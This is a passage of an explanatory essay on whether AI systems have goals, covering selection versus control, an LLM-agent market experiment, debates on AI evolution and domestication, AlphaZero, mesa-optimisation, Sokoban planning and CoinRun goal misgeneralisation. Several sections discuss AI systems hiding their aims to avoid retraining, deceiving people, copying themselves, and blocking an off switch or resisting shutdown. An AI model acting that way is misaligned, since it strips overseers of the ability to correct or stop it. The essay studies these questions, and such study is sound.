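Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* describes a further difference between natural selection and the thermostat. In *selection*, a process tries many candidates, gets a score for each and keeps the best. In *control*, a system has one course of action and must steer it as it happens. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't try many routes and then keep the best one. An observer can measure selection fairly objectively by comparing the winner with a randomly chosen candidate. Measuring control requires deciding what the missile might have done instead, and there may be no agreed way to do that.

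In Demski's distinction between selection and control, natural selection counts as selection, with genomes as the candidates and survival and reproduction as the score. But his best attempt at a definition was that only the final result matters in selection, whereas every step matters in control. By that definition, natural selection looks more like control, because its candidates are living things that succeed or fail in the real world. He kept it under selection anyway and admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the distinction.

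Demski also classes gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, as selection. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. At each step the training program calculates how the network's error would change if each parameter changed slightly, and then moves every parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope of the error

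A network with a single parameter, now at 3, might have an error of (parameter − 5)². The slope at 3 is 2 × (3 − 5), or −4. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves the parameter to 3.4, then to 3.72. An evolutionary method would make copies with random values near 3 and keep whichever did best. Gradient descent is faster because it uses the slope to choose a direction, but both methods end up with whatever scores well.

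An animal or a trained model in use is a controller, since it gets one life or one conversation at a time. People often build controllers by selection, and some controllers also run a selection process internally, as a chess program does when it compares possible moves. Alignment researchers call a trained model that does this a mesa-optimiser. Demski warned against worrying only about mesa-optimisers. A plant reaches complicated outcomes with no apparent search, and an AI system that worked like a very capable plant might still be badly misaligned.

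### Pressure on a system and optimisation by it

A system can be under strong optimisation pressure without itself optimising for what the pressure favours. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that makes this easy to see. Each run had 20 agents and 25 rounds, and in every round all the agents got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. They all used the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before the problem.

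Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but every token (roughly, a fragment of a word) that the agent wrote cost 1 unit. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent by picking one of the five most profitable survivors and having the model write a variation on its prompt. Nobody told the agents about the payments, and they had no feedback or memory.

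Over ten runs of the first market, average accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the second, average token use fell from 309 to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent, even though no rule penalised right answers. An agent that uses 309 tokens a round loses 209 units each round and is bankrupt by the fifth. Agents that write out their working use more tokens and get more answers right, so when the market removed agents that used many tokens, it also removed accurate ones.

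The rewriting alone might have caused these changes, so Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version with no payments, in which they removed two agents at random each round. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent in that version, though with ten runs the change was not statistically significant. The fall to 10 percent is therefore very probably due to selection. They couldn't attribute the rise in token use in the accuracy market to selection, because it was not clearly greater than in the version without payments.

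The optimisation happened in the token market, and the final agents were those that had not gone bankrupt. Someone who saw only those agents might say that they were trying to save money, but if the researchers made tokens free, each agent would go on answering just as tersely. The population would change only as the new rule altered which agents went bankrupt.

### The taste for sugar

Animals do want things, but what they want need not be what selection favoured. For our distant ancestors, sweet food was mostly ripe fruit and honey, which are rich in energy. Individuals that liked sweetness took in more calories, and in times of scarcity they left more offspring. Selection for calorie intake therefore produced animals that wanted sweetness. This worked as long as sweet food was rich in calories. Many people now enjoy drinks that are sweet but have almost no calories, which would be odd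 if they wanted calories.

In Okasha's terms, getting calories is the function of the behaviour and sweetness is its goal. He discusses a similar case, from the philosopher Larry Wright, of plankton that move up and down in the water during the day. They respond mainly to light, as experiments with lamps can show, but moving probably benefits them by keeping them away from predators. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the transfer of agency to AI, blurs this distinction by calling reproduction the primary terminal goal of humans. Reproduction may be the function of human motives, but people who use contraception are often acting on those motives while trying not to reproduce.

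AI training, like natural selection, rewards one thing and may leave the system pursuing another. Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, describes such cases as two nested levels of optimisation. The outer level is a slow but reliable test, such as death or bankruptcy. It shapes a faster inner process that learns from much less data but may be misguided. For a model trained on reward, the reward corresponds to calories, and sweetness corresponds to whatever the model comes to track because it accompanied reward during training. For instance, a model that people rate for helpfulness might learn to produce what sounds helpful to a rater.

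There are several objections to the parallel:

- **Gradient descent is more direct.** It adjusts the parameters that produce the behaviour. Natural selection adjusts a genome, which helps to build a brain, which then learns for a lifetime, so there is more room for a gap to open between what succeeds and what the animal wants.
- **AI developers can pass on what a system has learned.** *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares this with Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit traits that their parents acquired during life.
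- **Developers can look ahead.** If they notice that a model is pursuing the wrong thing, they can change the training. Nobody was in a position to correct our ancestors' taste for sugar.
- **The example starts with an animal that wants things.** It shows how a want can miss its function, but it gives no reason to think that training produces wants in the first place.

The first three objections suggest that mismatches in AI will be smaller or easier to correct, but don't rule them out. Plant breeders could look ahead too, yet Boudry and Friederich mention that breeding has sometimes made potatoes poisonous by reactivating a dormant gene. The last objection seems right. The parallel supports a claim about what a trained system may steer towards, but we would need separate evidence that it steers by anything like a desire, such as a version of Dickinson's test.

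### The domestication argument

Some researchers expect AI systems to acquire drives through natural selection, as animals did. Hendrycks (2024) argues that natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour, that it may become a dominant force in AI development, and that future AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because they vary, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Competition between companies and between countries creates the selection pressure.

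Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions too. For generations people have killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. So the three conditions alone don't imply selfishness. Hendrycks's conclusion depends on *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and AI systems meet that criterion. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. AI development also differs from ordinary evolution because developers borrow from rival lineages and make large design changes at once.

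They don't think domesticated means safe, since an army could breed AI systems to be lethal, just as people have bred fighting dogs. They also don't think market competition must make a technology more dangerous. Flying became safer because passengers and regulators punished airlines for accidents. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aviation, because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque. But their main conclusion is that if AI systems "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision, blind selection could give them a drive to preserve themselves and dominate others.

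Boudry and Friederich are less convincing when they reply to the objection that an AI system might hide its real aims if it understood how people were selecting it. They answer that only an already selfish system would do this, so the objection assumes what it sets out to prove. But a system with any goal that retraining would change could also hide its aims, because avoiding retraining would help it achieve that goal. This is instrumental convergence, which they explicitly set aside. Their argument therefore works better against Hendrycks than against Bostrom.

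### The exchange over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper in *PNAS* on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They too separated "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does, but they doubted that breeders would stay in control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, this is because farmers breed animals for traits that don't affect human control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken that control. They also warned that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours whatever escapes it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

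Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that developers have selected chess computers for ability for decades without making them harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess example is weak because chess skill is no use outside the game, whereas the skills that make a good coding agent also help it get round restrictions. Boudry has a better answer to the point that anyone can copy and modify models whose weights are public. Thousands of farmers with different tastes are still breeders, he says, and their differences make one selfish type less likely to win everywhere.

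*PNAS* published a short version of Boudry's criticism with a response, *Reply to Boudry* (2026), by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They argued that people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, so testing may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also argued that deception could give a system leverage over people and eventually let it reproduce outside human control. They cited experiments in which AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They said that evolution hadn't produced these abilities, but that they make an ecosystem scenario possible. Because so much is at stake, they wanted regulators to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible.

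Boudry replied the same month. *What Does AI Want?* points out that breeders have nearly always judged animals by outward traits, and that too much precaution can also lead to deaths, as he thinks opposition to nuclear power has. But his main argument is that the goals of evolved creatures are stable drives tied to a sense of self and an impulse towards self-preservation, while the "goals" of AI systems are narrow, context-dependent targets that involve neither. He makes a similar point about deception. A moth with deceptive wing markings has no idea what it is doing, but its genes have a stake in the result because they spread if the trick works. A deployed language model has no such stake, so he thinks it only appears to deceive.

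This is in tension with Boudry's earlier argument, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that deception reduces an AI system's fitness because companies retrain models that show it. If so, what a model passes on to its successors does depend on whether people catch it deceiving them, and training may favour deception that nobody notices.

His two kinds of goal also leave out a lot. Honeybees evolved in the wild, but if Okasha is right they want nothing, so wild evolution is not enough to produce desires. Okasha also observes that human goals are often fleeting and depend on context, and we usually still count them as goals. Boudry has probably described a particularly dangerous kind of motivation, and he may be right that current AI systems lack it. But that doesn't show that they have no desire-like states at all, or that a system pursuing a narrow target can't do serious damage. The agents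 that broke into Hugging Face that same month are an obvious test of his view.

### What can be tested

The disagreement about breeding is the easiest part to test. Müller and colleagues expect selection for ability to weaken human control, and Boudry doesn't. Researchers could adapt the experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues to select agents for success at coding, and measure how often they obey an instruction to stop. If obedience fell in the selected population but not in one where agents were removed at random, that would support Müller and colleagues. Pilgrim and colleagues have already shown that selection can ruin a trait it doesn't reward, but they chose two traits they knew to be linked, whereas the link between ability and obedience is in dispute.

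Boudry says that a truly Darwinian case of deception would need deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the trait on. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a close case, an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bidding for contracts learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more work. But those agents rewrote their own instructions, so selection between agents didn't produce the deception. A fairer test would keep each agent's instructions fixed and replace the least successful bidders with altered copies of the winners.

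It may be impossible to test whether a system *really* has goals. Okasha argues that no experiment can show that a system lacks intentions if it behaves in every respect as if it had them. Finding out whether AI systems have started to evolve is much easier. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking for five properties: whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether its prompts, memories or tools persist in later versions, whether anything introduces variation in them, whether some versions do better than others, and whether the system has access to resources such as cloud computers. A chatbot with no memory or tools has few of these properties. A coding agent that keeps notes, edits its own tools and can rent servers may have most of them, even if every goal it pursues came from a user.

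## Game-playing programs: pursuing an objective set by others

A chess program has a clear goal, because the rules of chess define winning and programmers build the program to win. Unlike a thermostat or natural selection, it also compares possible futures before it moves. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is a good example because DeepMind published its design, which is simple enough to follow.

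### How AlphaZero chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single algorithm that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It combines a neural network with a search procedure. For each position, the network gives every possible move a probability, which is roughly how promising the move looks. It also gives the position a value, an estimate of the final result from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

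The search then tries out continuations, 800 of them per move during training. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position that the network hasn't yet evaluated. The network evaluates it, and the search adds the result to the running average of every move that led there. AlphaZero took its search from AlphaGo Zero, an earlier Go program, which at each step followed the move with the highest score:

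score of a move = average value so far + c × move probability × √(visits to all moves here) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

Everything after the first plus sign is an exploration bonus, and c is a constant that sets its size. Suppose c is 1 and there are two legal moves. The search has visited move A 90 times, with an average value of 0.3, and move B 10 times, with an average of 0.1. The network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. A scores 0.3 + 0.6 × 10 ÷ 91, or about 0.37, and B scores 0.1 + 0.4 × 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.46. The search therefore visits B next, even though B has the lower average. If B's average stays at 0.1, its bonus shrinks with each visit, and after five more visits the search goes back to A.

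In a match, the program plays the move that the search visited most. In training, it plays both sides, and gradient descent then adjusts the network to reduce this error:

error = (result − value)² − sum over moves of (share of visits × log of move probability)

There is also a small penalty for large parameters. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player to move went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, so the network learns to value such positions more highly. The second term trains the network to give higher probability to the moves that the search ranked highly. Because the search usually improves on the network's initial probabilities, training the network to predict the search's results gives the next search a better starting point.

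AlphaZero began with random play and trained on 44 million games of chess in nine hours. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

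### Where the wanting might be

The network's value estimate is closer to a belief than to a desire to win. A spectator can be sure that White will win without wanting White to win. The estimate guides play only because the search favours moves with high values. If a programmer reversed the sign of the values in the search, the same estimates would steer the program towards losing, although the network's move probabilities would still favour good moves. So if AlphaZero has a desire-like state, it probably lies in how these parts work together rather than in any one of them.

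The search also scores finished games by the rules of chess, so the criterion for winning is part of the running program as well as its training. AlphaZero wins from many positions and against strong opponents, so it wants to win in the behaviourist sense.

However, AlphaZero pursues winning only in the decisions its programmers directed toward that goal. In the matches, it resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell below 5 percent. The programmers set that threshold, and the search never compared resigning with playing on. A person who badly wanted to win might have played on, hoping the opponent would blunder.

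### Why AlphaZero never resists being switched off

One possible explanation for why AlphaZero does nothing to stop people switching it off is that it doesn't care about anything. The talk abstract *Desire homuncularism* takes this view of AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, describing it as seeming to have no "skin in the game", and adds that an AI system indifferent to its goals is more like a tool.

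A simpler explanation is that AlphaZero can't prefer a future in which it stays on, because it has no way to represent one. Its chess network receives the placement of the pieces in the last eight positions, which side is to move, the castling rights, and some counts that the rules require. Its output covers 4,672 possible moves. The search simulates only legal moves, so none of the futures it compares contains a computer, a plug or an engineer. A passionate chess player would be just as easy to switch off if they could perceive and affect only the board.

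DeepMind could add an off switch to the game, so that on some turns an operator may stop play and the program can spend a move on blocking the switch. If a stopped game counts as a loss, blocking the switch will often lead to better results in the program's search, and the program will block it. If a stopped game counts as a draw, blocking is worthwhile only in positions the program values above a draw. In a position it values at −0.6, letting the operator stop the game is better, because a draw is worth 0. The program's behaviour changes between these versions without anyone adding or removing a desire. It depends on whether the program's model includes the switch and on how its objective scores a stopped game.

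The scope of the goal matters too. AlphaZero's objective covers one game. Staying switched on after the game ended would not help a program meet that objective, even if it had a detailed model of the building it runs in, but it would help a program that aimed to win as many games as possible over the next year. Ngo called this difference scale.

People could therefore mistake a narrow model or a narrow goal for a lack of desire. AlphaZero does not resist being switched off, but this is no evidence that a system with a wider model will behave the same way. Language models, for example, are trained on a great deal of text about computers and the people who switch them off.

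### Optimisers by design and optimisers by training

AlphaZero fits the best-known definition of an optimiser in alignment research. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition concerns a system's internal workings, whereas Orseau and colleagues looked only at behaviour. By this definition, only the one of Shah's two noughts-and-crosses programs that searches is an optimiser.

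AlphaZero's programmers wrote its search. Hubinger and colleagues were more worried that training could produce a search that nobody wrote. In that case there are two optimisers. The *base optimiser* is the training process, usually gradient descent, and the *mesa-optimiser* is the trained model, which does its own searching. (*Mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*.) The programmers choose what the base optimiser rewards, but not the mesa-optimiser's objective, which is whatever happened to produce good results in training.

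Suppose programmers reward a program for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The program might learn to aim for doors or for red things, and either would earn full reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, only a program that aims for doors would do what the programmers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues call this the *inner alignment* problem, a gap between what training rewards and what the trained system aims at. *Outer alignment* concerns the gap between what training rewards and what the programmers intended. The CoastRunners boat was a failure of outer alignment because the game's score rewarded the wrong thing.

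Ngo found the definition promising but objected to the phrase "explicitly represented". A programmer can point to the code that scores a finished game in AlphaZero, but it is much less clear what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly, even though people pursue goals. He also complained that the definition puts gradient descent, which only makes small local improvements, in the same category as people, who plan. Hubinger and colleagues similarly conceded that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

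### Learning to plan without a planner

Ngo predicted that an advanced AI system would end up planning even if its developers gave it no model of the world to plan with. Small-scale evidence for this now comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

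Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned Sokoban from reward alone, without being given the rules or a search procedure. Earlier researchers had found that such networks solve more puzzles when made to wait a few steps before moving, which could mean that the extra steps let them plan. But a collection of learned rules of thumb might produce the same effect, so Bush and colleagues examined the network's internal workings.

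They guessed that a planning network would track two things for each square: the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". They then trained *linear probes*, which are very simple classifiers, to predict these answers from the network's internal activity. The probes did far better than similar classifiers given only the board, so the network was probably computing the answers itself.

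Together, the answers for all the squares looked like a plan, with connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, working on several at once. In some cases, it started on an obvious route, then switched to a longer one, apparently after detecting that the first was blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, the decoded routes became better predictors of its later moves.

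To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. They designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. Then they altered the network's internal activity so that it represented "never" on squares along the short route, and a step or push in the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they also made random changes of about the same size.

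| Layer of the network changed | Player goes the long way (random change) | Box goes the long way (random change) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| Second | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| Third | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random changes sometimes worked, with widely varying success rates, but the targeted changes were much more reliable. This is strong evidence that the decoded plans help to cause the behaviour. It is less clear how far the result extends. The network's memory has the same grid layout as the board, which may make planning easier to learn and to detect. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they left open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in any environment.

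The Sokoban network probably comes close to being a mesa-optimiser, since it appears to search through routes and reject bad ones. But the probes decoded where the boxes would go, not a score for ranking arrangements of boxes. The boxes still ended up on the targets when the plan was changed, so the goal had stayed the same. In terms of belief and desire, the experiment found something like an intention to take a particular route, but it didn't identify what makes the network push boxes onto targets.

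To test whether a system stores a goal, researchers would need to change its destination. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions of this general kind to distinguish systems with a mechanism that stores and stabilises goals from those that only appear to have them. In Sokoban, researchers could look for internal activity that marks a square as a target, produce the same activity for an empty square, and see whether the network makes a new plan to push a box there. If it did so from many starting positions and found ways round obstacles, that would be good evidence that it stores a goal, but whether such a goal counts as a desire would still be open.

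### The coin at the end of the level

A trained system may also pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. The classic demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past hazards to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The network got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place.

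The network usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the hazards. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Unlike in CoastRunners, the reward had been correct. But in training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always led to the same place, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn.

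To test whether the learned goal could instead be described as reaching the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The network reached it 114 times and carried on through every time. But the training method also uses a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to its estimates. So the part that chose actions behaved as if the goal was to go right, the critic favoured the wall, and neither had learned to value the coin. Anyone who says that the system wanted something would have to specify which part they mean.

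In another of their games, the network got a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the network still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed how many it had. Keys had only been useful for opening chests, but the network pursued them as if they were a final goal.

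In CoinRun, more varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original finding and reported that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the network to find them anywhere. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reported an experiment in which a program behaved correctly after it was allowed to keep learning in the new levels without reward information. These remedies are easier to apply when someone already knows which two goals the training failed to distinguish.

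Langosco and colleagues said that they hadn't demonstrated mesa-optimisation. A network can go right and jump over obstacles without comparing plans. They also applied the Bayesian test of Orseau and colleagues to simple grid mazes. When the goal had moved and the program walked to its old location, the test gave a 99.99 percent probability that the program was an agent. When the starting point had moved and the program got stuck because it had memorised only one path, the probability was about 7 percent. Pursuing the wrong goal competently can therefore be good evidence of agency in the thin sense.

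### Does learning from reward make a system an agent?

Researchers routinely call game-playing programs "agents", and the philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks they are right to. His paper *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) starts from Fred Dretske's theory that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that learning has to establish the connection between the two. For example, a bird that has learned to peck at red pellets does so because some state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and pecking in that state brought it food.

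Butlin objects that an image classifier would pass this test. During training, it develops internal states that correlate with pictures of pandas and learns to output "panda" in those states. But it doesn't pursue anything, because its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, so it can't learn to give an answer for the sake of what follows.

A program that learns a game from reward is in a different position, because its actions affect what it faces next. Butlin's main example is DQN, which learned to play Atari games at about human level. DQN estimates how much reward each action will eventually lead to, and corrects the estimate using this difference:

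difference = reward now + γ × value of the best next action − old estimate

γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose opening a door earns nothing but leads to a room where the best action is worth 10 points. If γ is 0.9 and the old estimate for opening the door was 2, the difference is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2, or 7, so the estimate goes up. After enough practice, the program opens the door because of the reward that comes later. Butlin holds that a system is an agent if it learned to choose its outputs through a process sensitive to this kind of instrumental value.

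On this account AlphaZero should count as an agent, since it learned which moves lead to wins much later in the game. A program that only plans with a model supplied by its programmers doesn't count, because it hasn't learned anything. Butlin also counts a system as an agent after training stops, because its past learning still explains what it does. But Kenton and colleagues concluded that a finished policy generally isn't an agent.

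According to Butlin, two networks can behave identically even though only one is an agent, because their histories differ. Suppose somebody trains a second network to copy DQN's moves, giving it the correct move for each screen. Butlin wouldn't count the copy as an agent, because its own training took no account of consequences. A system's history is often the best guide to what it will do in new situations. Anyone who knew where the coins were during training, for example, could have predicted how the CoinRun network might go wrong. History is therefore useful for safety, since nobody can test every situation, though it seems strange for safety purposes to classify two systems differently if they would do the same things in all of them.

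In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin goes further and argues that systems which search ahead using a model of their environment can act for reasons. This would apply to AlphaZero but not to DQN, which learns the value of actions and chooses one without looking ahead. Neither argument shows that these programs have desires. Some philosophers connect desire with learning from reward, but in his 2022 paper Butlin explicitly distinguishes having a goal in his sense from a person having a goal in mind.

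### Is reward what a trained system aims at?

Even if reward makes a system an agent, that agent may not want reward. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that it is generally a mistake to expect it to. In the training methods he was discussing, reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the network. The adjustment strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, and those need not have anything to do with reward itself.

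Suppose somebody trains a robot to pick up litter by pressing a button whenever it puts some in a bin. The parts of the robot's network that are active at that moment mostly concern litter and bins, so training strengthens those parts. Later the robot may discover that it would also be rewarded if it pressed the button itself. Turner saw no reason for the robot to do so, since its training had never strengthened the pursuit of reward. The robot might even avoid the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less litter would end up in the bin.

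Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argued that it need not produce systems that seek reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always comes with reward. In CoinRun, for example, going right always came with reward in training, and the network kept going right when the reward was elsewhere. *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between the target states that a system acts to reach and the success metric by which it learns. After training, the system still acts towards its targets, but the metric no longer changes them. In people, who never stop learning, both processes run together.

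According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern disagreed and argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward. AlphaZero looks like a strong example, because its search scores finished games the same way training does. Turner, however, had written that he didn't expect a tree search guided by a network to aim at reward. He suspected that whether a system does so depends on how much of its computation is search done while it runs.

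They may be using "reward" in different ways. AlphaZero aims at a win under the rules, which is the event that earns reward, rather than at the number in the training program's memory, since no chess move could change that number. Turner's thesis is about the number, so he could accept that AlphaZero tries to win. He has since become less confident that this thesis holds for language models. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about getting reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a system that puts reward above everything else.

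### Hill's objection

In *Whence Machine Volition?*, the computer scientist Robin Hill argues that we shouldn't describe any of these programs as wanting something. She writes that AlphaGo does not "want" to win and that a neural network does not "want" to learn what a zebra looks like, because its code only adds to or subtracts from some numbers. Nobody thinks a printer producing blank pages is driven to use up all the paper. We talk about programs as if they had a will, she says, because our language offers few alternatives, but the behaviour we see results from the programmers' earlier will.

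Hill also asks where a desire could be in a Turing machine. This standard mathematical model of a computer consists of symbols on a tape, a set of internal states and rules for moving between them. Programmers can easily write down a goal in such a system, but Hill wants to know what produces the goal. If the answer is more data or another state, she asks where that came from. A random error can't be the source either, because an act of will is deliberate.

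This argument seems to rule out human desires too. A person's desires come from things like genes, upbringing or earlier desires, and if we trace them back far enough, we reach something that wasn't an act of will. If that doesn't stop people from wanting things, Hill needs another reason why it should stop machines.

Hill's premise that goals are "programmed in advance" is true of AlphaZero but doesn't fit CoinRun, where the programmers wanted the network to get the coin and nobody decided that it should go right. Hill could answer that going right isn't a goal. She distinguishes a machine that turns against people from one that does something undesirable that its programmers didn't expect, and the CoinRun network would be the second kind, like the printer. But the network jumped over whatever was in its way, while the printer doesn't get past obstacles to keep printing blank pages.

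## A language model that writes plans: can a system solve long tasks without wanting anything?

Suppose a town clerk asks a language model how to get more people to come to a public meeting. The model suggests an evening slot and free childcare. The clerk then asks how to keep attendance low without breaking any rules, and the model suggests a weekday morning and a small notice near the back of the local paper. Both answers are competent, and the clerk only had to change the question to get plans for opposite goals. To make AlphaZero play to lose, a programmer would have to reverse the sign of its values.

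### Predicting the next word

A language model takes in some text and gives every possible next token a probability. A program picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a plan of 500 words comes out a fragment at a time. In the first stage of training, gradient descent adjusts the model to give more probability to whatever token came next in text that people wrote. The error for each token is:

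error = −log (probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Suppose the next word in a story after "She put the kettle on to make" is "tea". Using natural logarithms, a model that gave "tea" a probability of 0.6 has an error of 0.51, while one that gave it 0.1 has an error of 2.3.

People often write to achieve a goal. To predict the next line of a campaign memo, it helps to work out how that campaign could win, whichever side wrote it. Training a model to predict text therefore encourages it to get better at planning for whatever goal the text implies. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, often with reward, and this may leave it with tendencies of its own.

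The clerk's first plan is highly optimised by Yudkowsky's measure if we rank meetings by attendance, and so is the second if we reverse the ranking. No single ranking of meetings explains both answers. The nearest thing to a constant goal is "give a good answer", which is about the answer, not the meeting. Such a model can therefore look like an optimiser without a goal.

### Soares's argument

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group, responded to people who thought language models had discredited older warnings about goal-directed AI. The models were capable, these people said, and yet they didn't seem to want much. Soares pointed out that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and argued that these were more or less the same fact. His argument goes roughly like this:

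1. Doing a long task means steering a large and partly hidden world into an unusual state.
2. A world like that produces obstacles nobody foresaw, so a plan fixed at the start will probably fail.
3. To succeed anyway, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way past it and head for the same target again. If every surprise sent it off towards a new target, it would rarely reach the first one.
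4. Returning to the same target like this is wanting in the behaviourist sense.
5. So a system that reliably succeeds at long tasks wants something, in that sense.

His example was a blender. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals, even without knowing how it worked.

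Soares's second claim, for which he admitted giving less argument, was that the target need not be the one that developers trained the system towards or that users asked for. The taste for sugar is an example. If both claims hold, developers could end up with a system that works towards a target they didn't intend and is very good at getting past obstacles, including people who try to shut it down.

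The third step is plausible because long tasks require very reliable recovery from obstacles. If a task contains 20 independent obstacles and an agent gets past each one 90 percent of the time, it will finish the task only 12 percent of the time. To finish half the time, it would have to get past each obstacle about 96.6 percent of the time, or 99.3 percent if there were 100 obstacles.

However, this covers only the obstacles that the tasks usually contain. An agent could recover from nearly every software error and still stop whenever a person told it to, because overriding people would seldom help it finish. One of Soares's readers made a related complaint that if the argument is true more or less by definition, it can't show that anything is dangerous without a further assumption about which obstacles a system will learn to overcome.

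### Is it only skill at planning?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, objected that a system may be good at answering "which action would maximise X?" without wanting X. We can test this by asking it about Y instead. If it does equally well, it may just be good at predicting what actions lead to. And if "wanting X" only means proposing good strategies for X when prompted, anyone can change what the system wants by changing the prompt. But arguments that AI is dangerous depend on people being unable to control or test what a system wants. Christiano thought Soares was using "want" in a weak sense to make the argument true, then in a stronger sense to make it worrying.

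Defenders of Soares quoted his earlier reply that nobody can get a complete plan out of such a system in advance. A plan for a biologist's next five years of experiments, for example, would need a branch for every possible result, including how to rethink the theory after each surprise, and would be far too large to write. So a person who asks for a full plan will either get nothing useful, get a plan to run a reasoning system as events unfold, or have to keep reporting what happened and carrying out next steps they don't quite understand. Soares thought the last two cases would pose the same alignment problem as an agent.

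A critic answered that people could still ask for one good action at a time. During a six-month project, for example, a reviewer could look at each hour of the system's work and rate how promising it seems. Training on those ratings might produce a system that aims only at actions the reviewer will approve. Companies seem to work a bit like this, since employees can complete a ten-year project while mostly trying to satisfy their bosses. Another participant replied that the people in a company still want plenty of things. The critic agreed, but doubted that any of those wants had to be long-run, and thought the danger depended heavily on how far in the future the wanted outcomes were.

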